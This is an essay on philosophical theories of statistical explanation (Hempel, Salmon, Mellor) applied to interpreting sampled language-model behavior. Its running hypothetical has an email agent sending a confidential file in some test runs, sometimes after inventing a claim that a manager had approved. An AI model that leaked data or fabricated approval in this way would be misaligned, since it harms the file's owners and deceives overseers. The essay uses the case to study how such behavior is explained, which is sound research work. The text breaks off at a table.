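# What Should Count as an Explanation in Interpretability When Model Behavior Is Statistical

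## How chance enters a language model's behavior

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to understand how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer's design, so engineers can read every weight and still not know why the network behaves as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the field to a natural science and treat a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. Their subject, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the answers in the causes at work inside the network. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "interpretability" for how models operate in general and "explainability" for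 why a model produced a specific behavior, but many researchers use "interpretability" for both.

Philosophers of science call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and the statements or facts that explain it the explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that the explanandum can be a particular event or something more general, such as a regularity.

The behavior to be explained in a language model is often probabilistic, because the model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed a résumé to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked whether the candidate should get an interview. They ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight prompts on which the answers varied. The model said yes 46.3% of the time on average across those eight. Asking why it said yes on one occasion therefore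 means asking about an answer that could easily have been no, even with the same prompt.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On some prompts the outcome was effectively settled before the first step, while on others several outcomes were possible at the start and the result was settled only as the model wrote out its reasoning.

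Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over what explains chance outcomes, such as a patient's recovery after taking penicillin, which usually but not always works, or the decay of a radium atom that might just as well have lasted longer. Knowing exactly where chance enters a language model's behavior helps us judge whether their answers apply to language models.

### From a prompt to the next token

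A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example of a customer-support agent. (An agent is a system that uses a model's output to take actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message.) The context is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has just four tokens, each standing for an action. The network turns the context into a list of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), where a real model would have thousands. Each token has a learned list of the same length, which for "look up the order"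 is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives that token's logit, 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. (In general, a learned constant is also added, but it is zero for this token.) The other three logits are 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request".

The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, the token's probability is

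$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, with a sum of 19.13, so "look up the order" gets 12.18 / 19.13, or roughly 64%. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the leading token and a higher one spreads it out, as Hydari and Iqbal's figures show:

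| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The network and its logits are the same in all three columns. Only the temperature differs, and the chance of a denied refund rises from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

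The software then draws a token using a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random. Each token is assigned a range of numbers as wide as its probability. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", a number from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects "escalate the case", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the context, the network computes new logits for the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. An early draw can therefore change everything after it. In an agent, a different token can also lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result for the model to read next.

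Developers could avoid the random draw by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A temperature setting of zero usually means this in practice, since the formula itself would divide by zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that people rarely want greedy decoding because it produces generic, repetitive text. Plain sampling fairly often picks an odd token that spoils a sentence, because there are so many such tokens, even though each is improbable. Developers usually compromise by sampling at a reduced temperature, cutting off the improbable tokens before drawing, or both.

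These settings help determine the probabilities. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, says that one network under different settings is effectively several different models. The refund table supports this, since "the probability that the model denies the request" has no value until someone states the temperature.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it:

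$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens of the output. The product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If a model writes 200 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, the exact text had a probability below one in a billion. Because almost any long output is extremely improbable word for word, people usually ask about a kind of output, such as any text in which the agent denies the refund. The probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it. Nobody can compute that sum directly for long outputs, because there are too many texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens. Researchers instead estimate the probability by running the model many times and counting how often that kind of output appears.

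### A fixed function and a draw

Researchers normally treat the network's computation as a fixed function that gives the same logits every time for the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions. Some networks add randomness during training, but the standard practice is to switch it off afterwards. On this view, chance enters only when the next token is sampled. Beckers splits each step into a deterministic process that yields a distribution and a second process that samples from it. *Heads or Tails* (2025) makes the same split by defining a language model as a conditional probability distribution paired with a sampling function that takes a random number.

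Even when a reasoning model is described as "exploring different paths," the randomness comes from sampling its text token by token, not from a random choice of path inside a standard network. A long chain of reasoning contains many more random draws than a short answer. Macar and colleagues conclude from this that a single chain is too little to interpret, and that researchers should study the distribution of chains a prompt can lead to.

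The fixed-function picture needs one qualification for models running on shared servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why commercial models give varying answers even at temperature zero. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of arithmetic, a different order can give a slightly different total. A user's logits can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. If the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift is enough to swap them, and the texts diverge from there. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this happening with greedy decoding, using one fixed prompt run alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches reproduced the original output, but in the fourth, a batch of eight identical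 prompts, the text differed from token 58 onward. One prompt isn't enough to show how common this is. The network itself is still not random, because the batch is an additional input that the user doesn't see but that anyone who controls the machine can hold constant.

An agent's behavior also varies because databases change and websites go down. Testers can replay recorded tool results to keep these conditions the same across runs.

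### The file-sending example

A hypothetical example makes theories of explanation easier to compare. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that handles office email. The agent has access to a confidential file, and a message asks for a copy. The testers run this scenario 1,000 times with the same model, sampling settings and recorded tool results. In 200 randomly chosen runs, they add a line to the prompt saying that the request is urgent. The prompts are otherwise identical. The agent sends the file in 30 of the 1,000 runs.

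| Runs | Number of runs | File sent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Without the urgent line | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| With the urgent line | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| With the urgent line, and the agent writes "the manager already agreed" | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| With the urgent line, and the agent doesn't write this | 180 | 6 | 3.3% |

The testers put the urgent line in the prompt. The agent itself sampled the sentence about the manager, after the prompt and before deciding whether to send.

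"Why did the agent send the file?" can mean at least four things in this case.

The question can be about one run. Someone reads the log of a run in which the agent sent a file and wants to know why it did so that time. What needs explaining is then a single sampled output. Running the prompt again draws a new sample, in which the agent most likely won't send the file.

We can also ask why sending had the probability it had. Judging from the counts, the agent probably has about a 12% chance of sending when the prompt is urgent. This is an output probability, meaning the probability of an output, or kind of output, for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. It may be hard to compute, but the weights, prompt and settings fully determine it, so it doesn't depend on which output happens to be sampled. Much interpretability research is already about output probabilities. In a typical experiment, researchers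 alter something inside the network and measure how the probabilities of certain tokens change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such experiments can support claims about the average effect of an edit over a set of prompts. They consider it largely impossible to verify claims about what the output would have been on one given prompt under an edit that nobody made. If they are right, researchers have better evidence for answering questions about probabilities than questions about single runs.

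A safety team might care more about the overall figure of 3%. This is a behavior rate, meaning how often a kind of output occurs over a stated set of prompts and runs. It depends on both the model and the mix of prompts. If the testers had put the urgent line in half of the runs, the same agent would have sent the file in roughly 6% of them. A measured rate also depends partly on chance, and repeating the whole test might well give 25 or 35 cases instead of 30. For this reason Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, denies that frequencies are easier to explain than single events. A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a probability of only about 0.03 of landing heads exactly 700 times in 1,000. The bias makes some frequencies more likely than others, but it doesn't determine which one occurs.

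The last thing one might want explained is the difference between two rates, here 12% and 0.75%. Because the testers inserted the urgent line at random, and the gap is far too wide to be a fluke, they can attribute it to the line. Macar and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with real models. They asked a model multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint ("A professor thinks the answer is (B)") and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. A difference is the easiest of the four things to explain, because the explanation can leave out whatever the two groups have in common. But it doesn't obviously explain what happens in a single run. The urgent line made sending the file sixteen times as frequent, yet the agent still didn't send it in 176 of the 200 urgent runs.

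Philosophers disagree about what would explain one of the 30 runs. Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s to the 1960s set the terms of the debate, required an explanation of a chance event to show that the event was highly probable. Wesley Salmon dropped that requirement and asked for the correct probability, high or low, together with the factors that change it. In a related formulation that Papineau (1985) discusses, a factor explains an outcome by making it more probable than it would otherwise have been. Michael Strevens holds that improbable outcomes can be explained, but that probable outcomes have better explanations. A mechanist would want a description of the process inside the model that gives sending its probability. Others think the right standard depends on what the person asking wants to know. Woodward holds that nothing explains the single run, because only the probability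 of sending can be explained. These philosophers would also have to agree on which probability the run had, since the table lists 3%, 12% and, if the agent wrote that the manager had agreed, 90%.

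## Explaining by making the outcome expected

Hempel held that we explain an event by showing that we should have expected it. His *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) starts with a case that doesn't involve chance. The metal lid of a glass jar is stuck, and it comes loose after a short time in warm water. Heat makes metal expand more than glass, and the lid warms up before the glass does. These laws and the facts about the jar together imply that the lid will loosen. Hempel called this a deductive-nomological explanation, where "nomological" means relying on laws.

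His example of a chance outcome is a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and quickly recovers. Penicillin doesn't always work, so the recovery doesn't follow logically from the treatment. Hempel still treated the explanation as an argument, but one whose premises only make the conclusion likely. Let F be the kind of case (an infection treated with penicillin), G the kind of outcome (quick recovery) and b the particular case. The argument is then

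$$
\begin{array}{ll}
p(G, F) = r & \text{(statistical law)} \\
Fb & \text{(facts of the case)} \\
\hline
Gb & [r]
\end{array}
$$

The first line gives the probability of recovery for treated infections in general. The $r$ in brackets is the degree to which the two premises support the conclusion that Jones recovers, and Hempel set it equal to the probability in the first line. If penicillin cures 95% of such infections, the premises support Jones's recovery to degree 0.95. Philosophers call this the inductive-statistical model.

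Jones's recovery is almost certain only relative to these premises. If his bacteria resist penicillin, another true law makes it almost certain that he won't recover. Hempel later added a requirement of "maximal specificity" to settle which law to use.

A statistical law is also more than a count of past cases. Hempel compared it to the claim that a four-sided die has a one-in-four chance of landing on a given face, which could be true even if nobody ever threw the die. Likewise, a count such as 24 files sent in 200 runs is only evidence about an output probability.

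Many explanations in physics work by making the outcome expected. Half of any large quantity of radon decays in 3.82 days, so about a quarter should be left after 7.64 days. This law doesn't determine whether a particular atom will decay in that time. But a 10-milligram sample contains more than 10¹⁹ atoms, so it is practically certain that between 2 and 3 milligrams will remain.

### Why the probability had to be high

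Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, wrote that a law-based explanation shows the "nomic expectability" of an event, meaning that the laws and circumstances gave us reason to expect it. He therefore required that the explanation make the event highly probable. Knowing only that an event had a 5% chance would have given us reason to expect it not to happen. On this view, anyone who had known the premises of a good explanation in time could have predicted the event.

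The philosopher N. R. Hanson objected that quantum theory can't predict when a radioactive atom will emit a particle, yet can fully explain the emission afterwards. Hempel replied that such an explanation is circular if it includes the fact that the emission happened, and that if it includes only the laws and earlier facts, it can show at most that the emission was highly probable.

Hempel's model therefore can't explain an unlikely outcome. Suppose Jones takes penicillin and doesn't recover. Under the model, the failure has no explanation unless his doctors find something else that made it likely, such as a resistant strain. Hempel thought that any exact minimum probability, even 0.8, would be arbitrary, but that the probability had to be fairly close to 1.

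Michael Scriven, another philosopher of science, thought this ruled out explanations that doctors give all the time. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but most people with syphilis never do. When a patient has paresis, we explain it by the earlier syphilis, even though paresis was unlikely. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain it, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a lottery that only ticket holders can win. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because a doctor who mentions the syphilis seems to tell us something about why this patient is ill and others aren't.

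### Mellor's defense

Mellor's *Probable Explanation* (1976) kept the link between explanation and high probability but rejected Hempel's reason for it. An argument is supposed to make it safe to believe its conclusion, but when we ask why something happened, we already know that it did and don't need convincing. If explanations should make their outcomes probable, it must be for some other reason.

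Mellor argues that we ask for explanations only of things that, as far as we know, might have been otherwise. Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia didn't seem bound to become allies, so people ask why they signed a pact. A sufficient cause rules out the other possibility. When we can't find one, a probability can still make the other possibility more remote, and a higher probability makes it more remote still.

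A cause can make an outcome more likely without making it likely overall. Heavy smoking makes lung cancer much more likely, and in that sense it helps explain a smoker's cancer, but most smokers die of something else. Mellor thought raising a probability mattered only because it helps make the probability high, so he didn't consider the cancer really explained until its probability passed one half.

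This also let Mellor handle an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Spraying poison oak with a weedkiller makes 80% of the plants lose their leaves and doesn't affect the rest. The spraying seems to explain why one plant lost its leaves but not why another kept them. Mellor agreed, and added that the same would be true if the weedkiller worked only 40% of the time, because it would still raise the chance of losing leaves.

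Mellor's main argument against Salmon and Richard Jeffrey, another critic of Hempel, is that nothing explains an event if it would have explained the event's absence equally well. Jeffrey said that if ten tosses of a fair coin all came up tails, we would understand this completely once we knew that the tosses were random and what their probabilities were. We would say the same about any other sequence, so Jeffrey's account fails Mellor's test. Mellor's own account passes because an outcome and its absence can't both have a probability above one half. On his account, the coin's fairness explains why the tosses weren't all heads, but it wouldn't explain why they were all tails if that happened.

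Jeffrey and Salmon could say that there was nothing more to know about the ten tails. Mellor replied that having nothing more to know doesn't turn what we do know into an explanation.

Whether this succeeds depends on why we should accept the test. If the same conditions really can produce either outcome, a complete description of them will be the same whichever occurs. Salmon and Jeffrey can accept that and still call the description an explanation. A high probability doesn't remove the difficulty, because even a 90% chance leaves the other outcome possible. This is why Woodward rejects both sides' explanations of single outcomes.

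### The gas and the pea plants

*Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (Strevens, 2000) uses "elitism" for the view that likely outcomes have better explanations than unlikely ones, and "egalitarianism" for the view that the size of the probability doesn't matter. Strevens looked in the history of physics for evidence about which view is right.

Suppose a gas fills the left half of a box, and someone removes the partition in the middle. The gas spreads through the whole box. According to statistical mechanics, which derives the behavior of gases from the motions of their molecules, the molecules could all stay on the left. But even with only 100 molecules, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding them all on the left would be (1/2)¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. A real box of gas contains vastly more molecules, so the chance is even smaller.

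Strevens argues that physicists accepted statistical mechanics because it made behavior such as the spreading of a gas overwhelmingly likely. If the size of the probability didn't matter, a theory that gave the spreading a one-in-a-thousand chance would have explained it just as well, and it would be hard to see why the high probability impressed anyone.

Hayley Clatterbuck replied, in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2022), that biology is a better place to test elitism, and that biologists favored theories that gave outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not these were high. Mendel's theory of inheritance is a clear example. Suppose two pea plants each carry one gene for red flowers and one for white, and red dominates. An offspring has white flowers only if it inherits the white gene from both parents, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. A rival theory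 that put the probability at 0.9 would make each white plant less surprising, but it would be a worse theory, because only about a quarter of the offspring are white.

An elitist can answer that the evidence for Mendel's theory was the proportion of white plants, which the theory did make likely. Hempel used the same kind of pea plants to illustrate his own model. With 1,000 offspring, the chance of between 220 and 280 white ones is about 97%. This answer works for the proportion, but it implies that the theory explains the proportion well and each white plant badly, even though both explanations use the same probability of 0.25.

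Strevens's argument also assumes that physicists' reasons for accepting a theory tell us what makes an explanation good. This assumption relies on "inference to the best explanation", the principle that we should believe the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, points out that philosophers often describe this as choosing the hypothesis that would explain best if it were true, but usually rely on theoretical virtues without showing that these track how well a hypothesis would explain. The debate over elitism is an exception, because it centers on what would explain best.

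Strevens's historical evidence is less decisive than it looks, because it fits elitism but doesn't require it. Under the ordinary rules of probability, evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if the hypothesis made that evidence likely, so physicists had a good reason to accept statistical mechanics even if high probabilities add nothing to an explanation. Mellor counted this link between probability and support in elitism's favor, because elitism would explain why the best explanation so often turns out to be the hypothesis that makes the evidence most probable.

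### Grading explanations by prediction

Interpretability researchers often grade an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the model's behavior, and call this "simulatability". *Self-CTRL* (2026) explicitly adopts this criterion and gives the example of a model that says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the statement is true, a user can predict exactly which prompts the model will refuse. The predictor can be a person or another model, and Hong and Roth tried both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

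Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. A model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, which usually differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. It made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. The study covered 18 models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions.

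The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the predictor makes a third fewer errors, so the gain is 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In a detailed check of ten models, all five predictors were wrong after between about 6% and 15% of explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

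Each model answered each question only once, so the predictors had to guess a single sampled output. To measure the effect, Mayne and colleagues sampled two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most likely answer. That predictor would have scored 77.8% on Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% for the real predictors, and 91.0% on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains about a third of the real predictors' shortfall from a perfect score on Qwen3-32B, and about a seventh on Gemma-3-27B.

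Even the ideal predictor, which always predicts the more likely answer, is wrong whenever the less likely one occurs, and Hempel's model leaves those same cases unexplained.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided this problem by asking about behavior rates. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. A predictor is given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and must judge whether the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped with this task. The tools usually identified both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior itself, but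 hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other.

### The barometer

Successful prediction isn't enough for explanation. Suppose a storm follows 90% of sharp falls in a barometer. The barometer falls sharply, and a storm arrives. This fits Hempel's schema, because a statistical regularity and a fact about the case make the conclusion highly probable. But the barometer doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure leads to both, and holding the needle in place wouldn't stop the storm. Mellor's requirement that an explanation raise the probability of the outcome doesn't rule out the barometer either, since storms are much more common after it falls than at other times.

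Hempel was more confident that every good explanation could serve as a prediction than he was of the converse. He discussed the white spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles, which reliably predict the fever, though nobody would say they explain it. He suggested that the link between the spots and the fever might not be a genuine law, since a small local dose of the virus might produce spots without the full disease. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because a link can be as reliable as any law even when it exists only because of a common cause.

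A predictor can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that a simpler model would give to texts, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% when they were told only the task and the possible labels. They could do this by labeling the texts themselves, without any information about how the simpler model worked. When the researchers replaced the labels with codes such as "Class_1", the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which label each code stood for.

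Mayne and colleagues tried to rule out something similar by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer. The borrowed explanations did worse, which they take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the difference was small. For the Gemma models, the gain fell from 35.0% to 33.2%, even though the borrowed explanations came from models with no access to Gemma's internals. Most of the predictive value evidently doesn't depend on that access.

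Asking about the effects of edits tests an explanation better than asking for forecasts. Someone who thinks the barometer causes storms will forecast them well, but will wrongly predict that holding the needle still prevents them. Karvonen and colleagues ask about the effects of edits, but only edits to the prompt. They state that their explanations are claims about behavior and don't describe the model's internal computation.

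### The 30 runs

In the file-sending example, Hempel's standard works well for the runs in which the agent didn't send the file. Without the urgent line, the agent had about a 99% chance of not sending it, which explains the 794 runs in which it didn't. With the urgent line, that chance was 88%, which explains the 176 urgent runs in which it didn't send the file, though more weakly. By this standard, the prompt doesn't explain any of the 30 runs in which the agent sent the file, which are the runs the testers care about.

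Hempel's standard can explain facts about the group of urgent runs, such as why the agent sent the file in some of them, but not why it sent the file in any particular one. With a 12% chance in each of the 200 runs, the agent was practically certain to send the file at least once and about 96% likely to send it in 15 to 33 of them. Mellor could add that the urgent line helps explain the 24 urgent runs in which the agent sent the file, because it raised the chance from 0.75% to 12%, but 12% is still far below one half.

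In the urgent runs in which the agent wrote that the manager had already agreed, it sent the file 90% of the time, so given that sentence, sending was the expected outcome in 18 of the 30 cases. But the sentence could predict the sending without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Something the agent wrote earlier might have led it both to invent the approval and to send the file. Even if the sentence did cause the sending, the agent wrote it in only 20 of the 200 urgent runs, so the explanation starts with an event that had a 10% chance, which Hempel's standard can't explain.

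Grading by prediction has the same problem. Without any explanation, the best guess for every run is that the agent won't send the file, and it is right 97% of the time. Suppose the predictor is then told that urgency makes sending sixteen times as likely. This is true and important, but it doesn't change the best guess for any run, so accuracy stays at 97% and the explanation's gain under Mayne and colleagues' formula is zero. Karvonen and colleagues' method would also miss the effect, because removing the urgent line lowers the sending rate by about 11 percentage points, and they count any change of 15 points or less as no effect.

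A better scoring method would use the predictor's probabilities instead of guesses. One common rule sets the penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened. A predictor who gives every run a 3% chance of sending gets an average penalty of 0.135. One who knows about the urgent line, and gives urgent runs a 12% chance and the rest 0.75%, gets 0.109. The explanation lowers the penalty by making the probabilities more accurate, even though it never makes sending the file the expected outcome.

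## Explaining by correct probabilities and relevant factors

In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), Wesley Salmon argued that a fact helps to explain a chance outcome if it changes the outcome's probability, whether that probability ends up high or low. The urgent line changes the probability of sending, so it helps to explain the 30 sendings even though it makes none of them likely.

Salmon had started to doubt Hempel's model in the early 1960s. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, he recalls that the example of a patient who recovers after taking penicillin made him think of vitamin C. Almost all colds clear up within a week with or without vitamin C, yet by Hempel's standard the vitamin explains the recovery, because recovery is highly probable after taking it. Similarly, even if most psychotherapy patients improve, we can't credit the therapy until we know how many similar people improve without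 it, which is why doctors use control groups. And if only a few patients improve, but clearly more than in an untreated group, the therapy can be part of the explanation. Salmon concluded that a high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining a chance event.

### The procedure

Salmon noticed that a question such as "Why did this infection clear up quickly?" already places the case in a class, here infections of a certain kind. His method, the statistical-relevance model, starts from that class:

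1. Find the probability of the outcome in the class as a whole.
2. Divide the class by every factor that changes this probability, and by nothing else.
3. List the probability of the outcome in each of the resulting cells.
4. Say which cell the case belongs to.

If A is the class and B the outcome, a factor C is statistically relevant to B within A when

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

The dividing stops when no remaining factor would change the probability in any cell. Salmon called such cells homogeneous, and determining whether a class is homogeneous is a separate problem.

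The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the method to streptococcus infections. Suppose the chance of a quick recovery depends only on whether the patient takes penicillin and whether the bacteria resist it. Penicillin doesn't help against resistant bacteria, and resistance makes no difference to untreated patients, so three of the four combinations have the same probability of recovery and form a single cell. The other cell contains the treated patients whose bacteria aren't resistant. To explain one patient's recovery, we give the probability of recovery for all infections, the probability in each cell, and the patient's own cell.

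The list includes cells that the patient doesn't belong to because a probability alone doesn't show what made a difference. If 90% of treated patients recovered, we would still know little about penicillin's effect without the recovery rate among untreated patients.

### The man who takes birth control pills

Salmon's best-known example is John Jones, a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the outcome follows with certainty from a true generalization and a fact about Jones. This argument satisfies even Hempel's stricter model of explanation, the one for cases that don't involve chance, although the pills have nothing to do with the outcome.

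Salmon's procedure removes irrelevant factors. For example, it might start with everyone in a town and the probability of becoming pregnant within a year. Dividing the town by sex changes the probability, which is zero for men. Step 2 forbids dividing the men by whether they take birth control pills, because their probability is zero either way. The women are divided by pill use, because the pills change their probability. The finished list has three cells: men, women who take the pills, and women who don't. Jones belongs to the first, so the explanation of why he doesn't become pregnant doesn't mention that he takes the pills.

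Hempel's model allows the pills as part of an explanation because it treats an explanation as an argument, and a valid argument stays valid when someone adds an unnecessary premise. Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### A list instead of an argument

A Salmon explanation consists of some probabilities and a statement of which class the case belongs to. Salmon thought this gives us everything we could have used to bet sensibly on the outcome beforehand, even if the sensible bet would sometimes have been against what happened. Such an explanation isn't an argument, because it has no conclusion for premises to support.

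This allowed Salmon to accept the explanation of paresis that Hempel had rejected. Untreated syphilis raises the chance of paresis from zero to about a quarter, so it is relevant. That explanation might satisfy us only because we assume doctors will someday find out what sets that quarter apart, so Salmon added a case from physics in which there is nothing more to find. Suppose an alloy contains radioactive uranium-238 and a stable form of lead, and one of its atoms decays during a particular minute. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so the chance that a given uranium atom decays in a given minute is roughly 3 in 10¹⁶. Learning that the atom was uranium is still informative, since a lead atom wouldn't have decayed. According to quantum theory, no further fact about the atom would change the probability.

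A relevant factor can make the outcome less likely. Suppose a game uses two bent pennies equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. If a toss lands heads and the player used the penny that favors tails, dividing the tosses by penny lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%. Salmon still counted the result as an explanation. He also counted it as an explanation if the game includes a fair penny and the head came from that one, although the probability is 50% both before and after the division.

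In 1971, Salmon considered and rejected the requirement that explaining facts increase the probability of the outcome. He saw it as a leftover from the idea that explanations are arguments. Summaries of his view often miss this. For example, *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022), which surveys theories of explanation for AI researchers, describes his theory as including that requirement.

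The hardest case for Salmon is a penny that favors tails but lands heads. "It landed heads because we used the penny that favors tails" sounds absurd. Salmon doesn't have to say that, because on his account the explanation is the whole list of relevant factors and probabilities, and he doesn't claim that the bias helped to produce heads. But many people who ask why something happened want to know what helped to produce it, and nothing on the list did in this case.

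### Jeffrey and the two sides of a coin

Richard Jeffrey had defended a similar view in 1969, and Salmon credited him with stating it especially well. Jeffrey thought that understanding a random process is enough to understand any of its results, as his example of the ten tails showed.

The view is easy to accept for a fair coin but more surprising for a biased one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a truly random coin that lands heads 90% of the time. On Hempel's model, the toss and the bias explain heads but not tails. Jeffrey and Salmon would object that the toss and the bias are the only things that affect either result. We therefore know as much about the causes when the coin lands tails as when it lands heads.

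The drawback is that the same facts explain opposite outcomes, which Mellor thought impossible. Salmon accepted this consequence, although he knew many people would find it hard to believe.

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon describes how the philosopher Peter Railton traced the disagreement to Hempel's phrase "nomic expectability", which combines the idea that an event falls under a law with the idea that we should have expected it. When the laws are strict, we should expect any event that falls under them. But the uranium atom's decay was very improbable, even though it follows a precise statistical law. Hempel refused to call such an event explained. Railton thought he should have kept the requirement of a law and dropped the requirement of expectation, and Salmon agreed.

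### Dividing the 1,000 runs

In the file-sending example, the starting class is the 1,000 test runs. If we treat the measured rates as exact, the probability of sending in this class is 3%. The urgent line changes that probability, so we divide the runs into two cells, those with the line (12%) and those without it (0.75%). To explain why the agent sent the file in a particular urgent run, we give these three probabilities and add that the run included the urgent line.

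Salmon's standard explains all 30 sendings from the prompt, whereas Hempel's explained none. The 24 urgent cases are like paresis, because the relevant factor raised the probability but left it low. The other six are like heads from the penny that favors tails, because the agent sent the file even though the division lowers the probability for those runs from 3% to 0.75%. The same list also explains the 970 runs in which the agent didn't send the file.

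The agent's own sentence about the manager is also relevant. By step 2, it splits the urgent runs again, into a cell with a 90% chance of sending and one with a 3.3% chance.

Salmon also proposed a measure of how uneven a class is, which makes it possible to compare these divisions. For each case, take the difference between the probability in its cell and the probability in the whole class, and square it. Then average the squares over all the cases and multiply by four, which puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. For the urgent line alone, this gives

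$$4\left[0.2\,(0.12-0.03)^2 + 0.8\,(0.0075-0.03)^2\right] = 0.0081$$

Dividing the urgent runs by the sentence as well raises the figure to 0.062. Both figures look small because sending is rare. Even a perfect sorting of the runs into those with a 100% chance of sending and those with none would give only 0.116. The urgent line therefore accounts for about 7% of that maximum, and the line and the sentence together account for about 53%. Under Mayne and colleagues' formula, the urgent line received no credit.

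### An icon that makes no difference

Now suppose the email program puts a flag icon on some messages, more often on those with the urgent line. The icon appears in 150 of the 200 urgent runs and in 400 of the other 800.

| Runs | File sent, with icon | File sent, without icon |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 of 550 (3.8%) | 9 of 450 (2%) |
| With the urgent line | 18 of 150 (12%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
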